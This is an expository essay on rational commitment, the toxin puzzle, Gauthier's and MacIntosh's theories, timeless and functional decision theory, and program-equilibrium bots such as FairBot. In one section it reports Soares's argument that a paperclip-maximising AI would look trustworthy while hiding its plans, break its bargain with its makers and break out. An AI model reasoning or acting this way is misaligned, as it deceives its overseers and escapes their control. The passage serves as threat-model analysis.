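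Gauthier thinks she should drink the toxin. He imagines that she could have herself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepted this as proof of her intention, a million dollars would be well worth a wretched night and a day's illness. Simply deciding to drink would get her the same money without the wretched night, so Gauthier thinks it must be at least as rational. McClennen's resolute chooser likewise avoids the burden of a commitment device.

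An objector can agree that a person offered the toxin should make up her mind to drink it, if she can, and still say that drinking it is irrational. Gauthier replies that a rational person would then have to get around her own rationality to get what she wants. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin." He acknowledges that Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on intention and planning, disagrees with him about how to resolve the puzzle.

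A woman who drinks the toxin is better off than if she had never formed the intention to drink it, since she has a million dollars and a day's illness instead of neither. Someone who carries out a failed threat is no better off for having formed the intention to carry it out. Gauthier treated the two cases alike in his earlier theory but not in his later one.

### The 1984 argument

Gauthier gave his first answer in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out several versions of the argument, which come down to four steps:

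1. It is rational to form an intention if doing so gives a person a higher expected payoff than not forming it.
2. Forming an intention to retaliate sometimes does this, because it may deter the other side.
3. Nobody can rationally intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
4. So when it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to retaliate if deterrence fails.

The cheating game shows when step 2 holds. Suppose the first player is certain to cheat unless the second threatens to punish him, and that a sincere threat deters him with probability d. If she makes no threat, she gets 1. If she makes one, she gets 2 when it works and 0 when it fails, an average of 2d, so threatening is better for her when d is greater than one half. If d is 0.9, she averages 1.8 by threatening, but one time in ten he will cheat anyway. On the 1984 theory she should then punish him and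 get 0, although she would get 1 by not punishing him.

There is no such threshold for an intention to return help. She gets 2 if the first player helps her and 1 if he does not, which is what she would have got without the intention. The intention therefore raises her expected utility, however small the chance that it will persuade him to help.

MacIntosh notes that the argument can look like wishful thinking, because Gauthier seems to infer that retaliation is rational from the fact that the person making the threat would benefit if it were. Gauthier replies that what is rational depends on what serves a person's ends, and that she can pursue those ends by choosing dispositions as well as individual acts. A person who always picks the act with the highest expected payoff cannot credibly threaten anyone, so she gets 1 in the cheating game. A person who picks the best disposition and then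 acts on it can expect 2d, so choosing the disposition is rational when d is above one half. But nobody would fear her disposition unless she was going to act on it. Gauthier concludes that retaliating is rational because having the disposition is, provided that nothing has changed except that deterrence has failed, which she knew might happen.

Looking back on this theory in 1994, Gauthier says it made a person's choices cohere over time. When a threat fails, she reviews her decision to make it. She carries the threat out if she still thinks the decision was right given what she knew then. She can drop it if the situation is quite different from the one she envisaged, or if she finds that she never had good reason to make it. Dworkin takes a similar position on permissibility in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

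### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Kavka accepts step 3 but reasons from it in the opposite direction. Retaliating would be irrational, so a rational person cannot simply decide to intend it, however much she would gain from the intention. Lewis rejects step 3. He thinks it can be rational to form the intention and irrational to fulfil it, and that we must judge the two separately.

Gauthier had replied that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency, because he is judging two different actions, forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow. He does find it sad that doing what one should may cause one to do what one should not.

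Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that a policy does not require these actions in the sense that Gauthier needs. In the cheating game, the second player gets 2 because the first believes she will punish cheats. Actually punishing him adds nothing to that benefit. If she is disposed to punish, she will do so when he cheats, but Parfit regards this as an unwelcome side effect of a useful disposition. One can accept a policy and its side effects without thinking that the side effects are rational.

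Parfit also tries to show where Gauthier's principle leads. Two people live on a desert island, and each can tell what the other is disposed to do. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb that would kill them both, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can keep his freedom only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows the bomber will carry out the threat. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a rational disposition, it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die.

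Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later held that people need not act on a disposition once they learn that acquiring it made their lives go worse. Parfit then changed the example so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not learned to ignore threats. Rescuers have also just landed on the beach, so handing over one coconut would soon lead to freedom. Because acquiring the disposition made the man's life go better, Gauthier's revised view again implies that he should refuse. Parfit sees no reason for the man to refuse and be killed just because the disposition once saved his life.

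In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks taking the drug was rational but the acts it produced were irrational. Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are rational because they help to convince the robber. Parfit answered that we can suppose the robber watched the man take the drug and knows how it works. The acts then only do harm, yet they still come from an advantageous disposition.

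Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory rather than the standard one. Parfit accepts this for the sake of argument, but denies that it makes the theory true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and agreed that such beliefs could be useful but false.

The island and robbery examples may not persuade someone who thinks rationality can require people to keep a commitment even when doing so is worse for them. Parfit's point about side effects relies less on intuition. To answer it, Gauthier has to explain why an intention that was worth forming gives a person a reason to act after it has failed. By 1994 he no longer thought such an intention always gives a person that reason.

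### Better off than if one had never committed

*Assure and Threaten* begins with Hume's two farmers. The one whose crop ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will never deal with his neighbours again. He is also a poor liar, and his neighbour will help him only in response to a sincere assurance of help in return. He cannot give that assurance if he knows that, once his neighbour has helped him, he will have sufficient reason to do nothing.

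Gauthier considers several ways for a defender of the standard theory to escape this. One is that the farmer's reasons change, so that returning the help looks best when he gives the assurance and worst when it falls due. But the farmer can foresee the change, so he still cannot sincerely say that he will help. Another is that the farmer should make himself believe, falsely, that returning the help is rational. Gauthier regards this as an admission that reasoning correctly by the standard theory defeats its own purpose. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by all the consequences of using it, including the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it selects. A farmer whose way of reasoning lets him give sincere assurances gets his crop harvested.

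Gauthier still has to say which commitments a rational person keeps. She does not have to keep them all. If she promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, she may break the promise. But she can't be free to break a commitment whenever she could have made a better one. Suppose she offers $100 for something that is worth $100 to her, when she should have known that the owner would take $50. If she felt free not to pay whenever she later found that she had offered too much, nobody who understood this would sell to her.

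In Gauthier's solution, an agent carries out a commitment if she expects to end up at least as well off as she would have been had she never made it. Otherwise she does whatever is best for her now. The promise to meet fails this test, but the offer of $100 passes, even though a lower offer would have been better. Gauthier uses the term "assurance" for a commitment that the agent expects to pass the test.

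In the returned-help game, the second player gets 2 if she returns the help. If she had not committed to returning it, the first player would not have helped her and she would have got 1. She therefore returns it, even though not returning it would now give her 3. In the cheating game, she gets 0 if she punishes a cheat. If she had never threatened him, he would have cheated and she would have let it pass and got 1. She therefore does not punish him, and since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely threaten to.

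Gauthier's example of a threat has the same order of payoffs as the cheating game. Two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one plans to stop contributing because the other will need to maintain it anyway. The second farmer threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the first still stops and the second carries out the threat, the second has no usable lane. Had he made no threat, he would have had a lane that he maintained alone.

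Gauthier later treated assurances and threats differently because receiving help shows that an assurance has worked, while a defied threat turns out to have been a mistake, however sensible it seemed at the time. In 1984 he had asked only whether the original decision was reasonable given what the person knew then. He later thought that carrying out a failed threat meant ignoring what she had learned since.

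### The useful commitments that are lost

The new test also rules out some friendly commitments. Gauthier gives an example in which the second player does not know in advance what she will get if she returns the first player's help. If he does not help, he gets 9 and she gets 5. If he helps and she does not help in return, he gets nothing and she gets 10. If he helps and she returns it, he gets 10, and she gets 8 with probability 0.8 or 0 with probability 0.2. She learns which before she decides whether to return his help.

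A commitment to return the help whatever happens would give her 6.4 on average, which is better than 5. But if she is unlucky, keeping the commitment would leave her with 0, which is worse than 5, so she would not keep it. She can sincerely offer only to return the help if her luck is good. That gives the first player an average of 8, less than the 9 he gets by not helping, so he refuses, although both would have expected to gain from the full commitment.

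Gauthier accepts this result because he thinks no theory can avoid such losses. What looks best in advance may look disastrous later, and a person cannot always do well by both standards. In one version of the cheating game, punishing leaves the second player with −50 instead of 0. If her threat deters with probability 0.99, she gets 1.48 on average by making it, compared with 1 if she doesn't. Under the 1984 theory, she can make the threat, but if it fails she has to bring on herself a disaster she could still avoid. Under the 1994 theory, she avoids the disaster but can never make the threat. Gauthier decided that a person's reasons for acting must serve her aims as she sees them when she acts.

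Gauthier can still defend carrying out some threats, because he allows people to commit themselves to policies as well as to single acts. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. A particular act of retaliation may cost more than it brings in, even allowing for its effect on the firm's reputation. But the firm may still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy, and in that case Gauthier thinks it is rational to retaliate.

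The same reasoning can make it rational to punish a cheat. Suppose the second player plays the cheating game once with each of ten strangers, none of whom ever hears about the others, and commits herself to punishing any who cheat. Without threats she would get 1 from each, or 10 in all. If eight deal honestly and two cheat, she gets 16 even after punishing both cheats. If the last stranger is one of the cheats, she therefore has a reason to punish him, although letting it pass would bring her total to 17. If only four of the first nine had dealt honestly, she would have no reason to punish the tenth for cheating, since she would end up with 8, less than the 10 she would have got without threats.

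Her luck with other people seems a poor reason to carry out her threat against this person. Parfit's objection to the man who keeps his coconut applies here too, because past gains are supposed to justify a present loss. The policy also cannot include a threat like the one that would leave her 50 worse off, because no run of successes in ten games could make up for that loss. Gauthier calls such threats apocalyptic and says that a rational person cannot sincerely make them. He adds that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people, because the rational response might be a policy of resisting them.

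### Does the test separate promises from threats?

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has argued that Gauthier's second theory draws an odd distinction. One example in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves before the other. The first player will make his cooperation 80 per cent likely, but only if the second player makes it certain that she will cooperate afterwards, whatever he has done.

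Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her, mutual defection 2, and cooperating with someone who has defected 1. Without the commitment, both defect and she gets 2. With it, she gets 3 four times in five and 1 otherwise, an average of 2.6. The commitment benefits her on average if the chance that he cooperates is above one half. The threshold is the same for a threat in the cheating game, because in both cases she gains 1 if the commitment works and loses 1 if it fails. Although the commitment to cooperate sounds like a promise, it fails Gauthier's test in the same way as a threat, because one time in five she would have to cooperate with a defector and end up worse off than if she had never committed herself.

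| Commitment that has fallen due | Payoff if she keeps it | Payoff if she had never made it | Gauthier's 1984 theory | Gauthier's 1994 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning help | 2 | 1 | Keep it | Keep it |
| Punishing a cheat, where d was above one half | 0 | 1 | Keep it | Drop it |
| Returning help after bad luck | 0 | 5 | Keep it | Drop it |
| Cooperating with someone who has defected | 1 | 2 | Keep it | Drop it |

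The commitments the test excludes are single gambles that have gone wrong, whether they would harm the other player or help him. The test therefore cannot support a general preference for kindness over retaliation. This does not make it inconsistent, and Gauthier had already accepted a similar result in his example about uncertain costs.

MacIntosh also doubts that the test's comparison is as important as Gauthier thinks. A person who returns help gives up something she could have kept, just as a person who punishes does. MacIntosh says that the two sacrifices differ only in degree, and in the two games here they are the same size. The person who returns help is at least better off than if she had never committed herself. But a person who refuses to make threats also gives up a good chance of her best outcome. If d is 0.95, she accepts a certain payoff of 1 instead of an expected payoff of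 1.9. MacIntosh suggests that Gauthier's later theory amounts to choosing intentions to avoid the worst outcome, whereas his earlier theory was to choose them by expected payoff.

Gauthier would probably not accept that description. He says that a rational person cannot make the threat, because she knows she would have no reason to carry it out if it failed, not that the threat is a bad bet. This reply works only if retaliating is irrational once a threat has failed, and his two theories disagree about this. MacIntosh concludes that intuition does not decide between them.

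### The reversion problem

A more basic objection is that neither theory gives a person a reason to keep her commitments. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, and Mark Vorobej had already raised a version of it against the 1984 theory. The best disposition before an attack is a readiness to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, the best is a readiness not to. If acts are rational when they come from the best disposition, a person who has been attacked should change her disposition and not retaliate. Since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely intend beforehand to retaliate.

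MacIntosh argues that the same thing happens to promises under the 1994 theory. Once the first player has helped, the second gets 3 if she forms a new intention to keep the benefit and acts on it, and 2 if she keeps to her old intention. If she can choose her intentions again at this point, she will choose the new one. The first player can predict this, so he does not help, and both players get 1, as backward induction implied. Parfit makes a similar point about promises that a person could break quickly and in secret. Being trustworthy benefits her while she is negotiating, but it may no longer do so when she has to keep the promise.

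In MacIntosh's account, Gauthier answered the objection to his first theory by saying that the person had already allowed for the possibility that her disposition would fail when she chose it, so reconsidering it after an attack would count the same fact twice. MacIntosh replies that the situation has changed, because the disposition might have prevented the attack when she chose it but can now only add to the harm.

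Gauthier also suggested, in correspondence with MacIntosh, that a person whose commitments lapsed in this way would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way, since others would know her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks this shows only that she would benefit from a way of deliberating that did not lapse. As long as her aims stay the same, she will have the same reason to abandon her commitment once it has had its effect.

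The reply is more promising for returning help than MacIntosh allows. Under the 1994 test, once the first player has helped, she compares keeping her commitment with never having made it, rather than looking for the best intention afresh at each moment. Keeping it is still better, since 2 is more than 1. For the reversion problem to arise, MacIntosh has to assume that she may also reconsider whether to keep using the test, and that she should do so by looking only at what will happen from now on. Gauthier rejects that assumption because people who reason in his way do better over their lives as a whole. But a critic such as Parfit can agree that they do and still deny that each of their acts is rational.

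### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh's own solution is for the person to change her desires. He keeps the standard view that a rational act is one that best serves the desires a person has when she acts. But if her present desires prevent her from making a commitment she would benefit from making, those desires give her a reason to replace them. In the cheating game, the second player would come to want to punish cheats whom her threat had a chance of deterring, strongly enough that she preferred punishing them to letting the cheating pass. She could then sincerely threaten the first player. If he cheated anyway, she would punish him because that was what she now wanted most.

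This avoids the reversion problem, because going back to her old desires would prevent her from getting what she now wants. It also limits retaliation, because her new desire would give her no reason to punish him if she discovered that no threat could ever have influenced him.

Kavka had described a similar change as self-corruption and thought it would take something like re-education. MacIntosh believes that a fully rational person's desires would change without outside help, just as her beliefs change in response to evidence. He compares the change with growing up. Small children want things for themselves, but adults can tell whether a child sincerely cares about others and give rewards only when she does. Children therefore have selfish reasons to acquire unselfish aims, and most people do not regard the result as irrational.

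MacIntosh also argues that theories which do not allow such changes contradict themselves. Suppose a pill would give the second player a desire to punish cheats, and so raise her expected payoff from 1 to 1.8. If a theory implies that she should do whatever serves her aims, it implies that she should take the pill. But if the theory also implies that she should not intend acts that go against those aims, MacIntosh thinks it follows that she should not take the pill. Kavka, Lewis and Parfit would deny that this second conclusion follows. They think it can be rational to cause oneself to have an irrational intention, so she should take the pill and the theory does not contradict itself.

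Lewis had acknowledged in a footnote to his 1984 paper that giving oneself an intention might involve giving oneself a new desire to carry it out. Fulfilling the intention would then be rational in a sense, but he thought it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire did not fit with the person's other desires. Retaliating would satisfy that one desire without serving her desires as a whole.

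MacIntosh could reply that the second player's desires as a whole have changed, and that she no longer objects to the harm retaliation would do in this one kind of case. But, as with anger, a second player who comes to value punishing a cheat at more than 1 is no longer playing the cheating game. MacIntosh's proposal lets her leave that game before the first player moves. If she has not changed her desires by the time he cheats, punishing him is still worth 0 to her and letting it pass is worth 1.

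## When prediction gives a reason to cooperate

For Gauthier and MacIntosh, the second player's reason to make the last move comes from something she did before the first player acted, such as committing herself or changing what she wants. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), it comes from the first player's forecast. If he predicts her by working out where her reasoning will lead, her reasoning determines both his forecast and her act, even though he makes the forecast first.

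### The timeless decision procedure

TDT treats a choice as the output of a computation, much as 12 is the output of adding 5 and 7. Two calculators that add these numbers will both show 12, although neither affects the other. Likewise, two people who correctly work out what the same decision procedure outputs for the same problem will get the same answer.

An agent who follows TDT goes through four steps:

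1. She describes her choice as the output of the computation she is now carrying out.
2. She marks every place where that computation runs or where someone predicts its result. One is her own head, and another may be a predictor's model of her.
3. For each possible output, she supposes that the computation gives that output in all the marked places at once. She leaves everything that does not depend on the output as it was, and works out her expected payoff.
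4. She chooses the output with the highest expected payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can treat her own choice and the predictor's forecast as both depending on the output of her reasoning. The forecast then matches her choice, so she gets $1,000,000 if the output is "one box" and $1,000 if it is "both boxes". She therefore takes one box. If the predictor's model of her only probably matches her reasoning, she weights the cases where it matches and where it doesn't by their probabilities.

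The third step separates TDT from evidential decision theory (EDT). In Yudkowsky's example, a gene makes people prone both to chewing gum and to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. For people without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Most people who chew have the gene, so chewing is evidence of a higher risk of death, and a simple version of EDT advises against it. A TDT agent asks what depends on the output of her computation. Her genes don't, so she chews the gum and lowers her risk. Some defenders of EDT argue that it also recommends chewing, because a person who notices her own urge to chew learns nothing more by chewing. According to Yudkowsky, they believe that the same argument favours taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

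*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* compares the theories by how much of the world they let vary when an agent imagines acting differently. EDT varies everything correlated with the act, while CDT varies only the act and its effects. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed later, falls between the two. An FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision function gave a certain output.

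These suppositions are hard to interpret. A computation with fixed inputs has only one possible output, so all but one of the outputs the agent considers are logically impossible, like 5 and 7 adding up to 13. Yudkowsky accepts this and thinks every theory of choice has the same problem. An agent who has not finished deciding does not yet know which outputs are impossible. He criticizes causal decision theorists for imagining that they take one box while a perfect model of them takes both, which they could already see is impossible.

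A causal decision theorist can answer with a different test. If some force that the predictor did not foresee pushed her hand towards the opaque box alone, she would find it empty, as her theory implies. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment can decide between the theories, because they disagree only about the results of choices that nobody makes.

### Playing against a twin

Suppose the two players in the returned-help game must choose at the same moment whether to help each other. If both help, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which game theorists call helping "cooperating" and refusing "defecting". A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

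Suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself in the same situation. If she is a causal decision theorist, she defects, because she cannot affect her twin's choice. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1. Under TDT, she recognizes that the same computation runs in her head and her twin's, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. The outcomes worth 3 and 0 are impossible because they would require one computation to give two different outputs, so she cooperates to get 2 rather than 1.

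EDT also recommends cooperating, because her choice is excellent evidence of her twin's. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that few people will ever face such an opponent, but copying is normal for software. Different people might use near-copies of the same program to act for them.

The argument is older than TDT. In the 1960s, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. J. V. Howard later compared them to two good students who work on the same sum and must get the same answer. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality", and Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of it.

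Hofstadter thought the players only needed to know that they had similar mental abilities. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this claim controversial, to say the least, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They quote the economist Ken Binmore, who warned that a player who assumes everyone reasons as he does may end up like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if only the others had played correctly. Binmore's warning applies to anyone who treats a stranger as a twin because both are clever, but not to exact twins.

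### How much dependence is enough

Most pairs of players are neither twins nor wholly unrelated. Paul Christiano, one of Barasz's co-authors, measures how closely the other player's choice goes with one's own as

C = P(they cooperate if I do) − P(they cooperate if I defect).

In his example, two civilisations that will never meet again see each other through a wormhole, and one person from each plays a single game. A player who cooperates takes on a 1 per cent chance of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2 per cent chance of dying. Each player's risk is 1 per cent if both cooperate and 2 per cent if both defect. Cooperating adds 1 percentage point to a player's own risk, but the change in the other player's likely behaviour lowers it by 2C points. For a selfish player who accepts this kind of reasoning, cooperating is worthwhile if C is above 0.5.

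Let C be the probability that the other player cooperates if the first player does, minus the probability that he cooperates if the first player defects. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when C is greater than what the first player loses by cooperating divided by what he gains from the other's cooperation. This threshold is 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, where the loss is 1 and the gain is 2, and 0.001 in Newcomb's problem, where they are $1,000 and $1,000,000. If a predictor is equally accurate about both choices, C is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the accuracy has to be above 75 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 50.05 per cent in Newcomb's problem. For example, suppose mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 1, and the other player predicts with 90 per cent accuracy and cooperates only when he predicts cooperation. The first player then gets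 1.8 on average by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting.

Christiano thinks C is probably not zero between strangers but could be extremely small. Two strangers can already see part of what they have in common, for instance from how other people have played the game, so their own choices reveal little more. He also accounts for kindness by adding K to C, where K is how much I value the other player's survival as a fraction of my own. Someone with a K of 0.3 would need a C of only 0.2.

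### Who responds to whose choice

C can be high because two players think alike, or because one predicts the other and acts on the prediction. I have a reason to cooperate with another player when their conduct depends on mine, but my ability to predict them is not itself a reason.

Newcomb's predictor and the hitchhiker's driver both act on a forecast of someone else's choice. The first player in the returned-help game does the same if he helps only when he expects the second player to return the help. Suppose she decides what she will do before she learns whether he has helped, and his forecast is right with probability a. She gets 1 + a on average if she decides to return any help and 3 − 2a if she decides to keep the benefit, so returning help is better for her if a is above two thirds.

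Suppose instead that I can predict the other player perfectly, but nothing it does depends on me. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on FDT, illustrates this with a parable about a being called Omicron, who puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever the chooser is going to do, and lets her take either or both. An agent who follows TDT or FDT takes only one box from Newcomb's predictor, but she takes both from Omicron because leaving the $1,000 would gain her nothing.

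An unconditional cooperator is like Omicron. I know that it will cooperate, and it would have cooperated even if I had been about to defect, so C is zero. I get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Soares compares such a player to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer the feeling, which many people have, that defecting against an unconditional cooperator is ungrateful. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, which would give it a small chance of a larger outbreak, but viruses hardly ever do this. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus can be treated as always cooperating, by not mutating, and nobody thinks she should return the favour by infecting her friends. They add that the case would be different if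 the virus could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly, or if she cared about viruses as much as about her friends. Most people care somewhat about a generous human stranger, which may explain much of the discomfort, but the payoffs should already include that concern.

Soares describes an exception. Suppose 10 per cent of the players one meets are rocks, and the other 90 per cent cooperate only with people who would cooperate with both them and a rock. With the payoffs used here, someone who cooperates with everyone gets 2 each time. Someone who exploits the rocks gets 3 from them but only 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.2. A player should therefore cooperate with the rocks, since the other players respond to how she treats rocks.

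Two players who try to predict each other may also never reach a decision. If each starts by running a complete model of the other, that model must contain a model of the player running it, and so on without end. Studies of programs that read each other's code have found ways to avoid this regress.

### When one side cannot read the other

Soares tells the Omicron parable to correct the belief that agents who follow theories like TDT are naturally friendly, at least towards one another. He thinks they cooperate only when it serves their goals. He applies this to some people's hope that an advanced AI with its own goals would leave humanity a share of the universe as its side of an unspoken bargain.

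His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Its makers can keep it locked up or release it, and they would like to release it only if it will later give them half of the universe. Suppose they cannot tell whether it will, estimate the chance at 50 per cent, decide that an expected quarter of the universe is good enough, and release it. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so keeping the bargain does nothing to get the AI released, and breaking it doubles the number of paperclips.

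In this example, an AI that will share gets half the universe if its makers release it, and one that will not share gets all of it. Sharing is better for the AI only if its makers are more than twice as likely to release an AI that will share as one that will not. An AI that could make its intentions readable would therefore have a reason to do so, but Soares thinks it would have a stronger reason to look readable while hiding its plans. He expects that a sufficiently capable AI would break out. He also suspects that anyone who understood an AI well enough to make the bargain could build one that needed no bargain. These guesses about engineering could be wrong without affecting the argument that a bargain fails if one side cannot respond to what the other will really do.

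### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists and economists have studied mutual prediction through games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's source code and chooses an act for its player. The economist Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard analysed such games in the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are the submitted programs.

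The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot punishes the switch by defecting, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

The same method works in many other games. Each program plays its part in an agreed plan if the other program matches, and otherwise does whatever hurts the other player most. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that an equilibrium of this kind can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player more than she could secure if everyone else tried to minimise her payoff. This result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but it applies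 to games played only once.

In the ordinary returned-help game, the first player refuses to help in every Nash equilibrium. If the players submit programs, returning help can also be part of an equilibrium in this game, because the first player's act can depend on the second player's program. Suppose his program helps only if hers returns help, and hers does. Both get 2. If she switches to a program that keeps the benefit, his program does not help and she gets 1.

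Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that two copies of CliqueBot will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Barasz and colleagues predict something like all-out war between incompatible cliques. Checking the code less strictly can be worse. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

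### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

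It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both to wait for the other and then defect. In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

1. Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If PA contains a proof of φ, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so φ will be true.
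3. PA can prove step 2, since it follows from FairBot's code.
4. Löb's theorem says that if PA can prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true", PA can also prove φ itself.
5. So there is a proof of φ. Each copy finds it, and both cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different code, even in different programming languages. It assumes an unlimited search for proofs, but Critch showed that programs with a limited search can cooperate in the same way if the limit is high enough.

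Two FairBots cooperate because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares DupocBot, a version of FairBot with a limited search, with its mirror image, CupodBot. CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous, because the same reasoning now produces a proof of defection.

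Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open question about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code turns it into the other, so the two must do opposite things. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with about 159,000 lines of code in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. AI agents wrote most of the code.

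FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests.

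The second test needs slightly stronger axioms. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, one has to show that PA does not prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. If PA contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement, including that one. PA cannot prove that it is free of contradictions, a result known as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) derives as a special case of Löb's theorem. So PrudentBot runs its second test in a system that adds the consistency of PA as an axiom.

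PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this type will cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot and checks only how its opponent treats it. FairBot provably cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it, so such a program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write another that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues mention TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they could not use that to define a precise sense in which PrudentBot is best. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in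 one-round prisoner's dilemmas. Real agents do not exchange perfectly reliable copies of their code, and the searches for proofs could take impossibly long.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by simulating it, but two programs that simulate each other can get stuck in an endless regress. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, εGroundedFairBot cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent acts against it and copies that action.

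Suppose ε is 1 per cent and the program meets itself. The first copy will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that move, and both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. This program instead copies the opponent's move in the simulation.

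DefectBot can exploit εGroundedFairBot only slightly, getting 1.02 on average while εGroundedFairBot gets 0.99. A player who knows she faces εGroundedFairBot still does better by cooperating, which gets her 2. In Christiano's terms, C is 0.99. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that simulating programs and FairBots that search for proofs cooperate with each other, so players don't have to agree on a method in advance.

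| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| εGroundedFairBot | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε | Cooperates | Cooperates |

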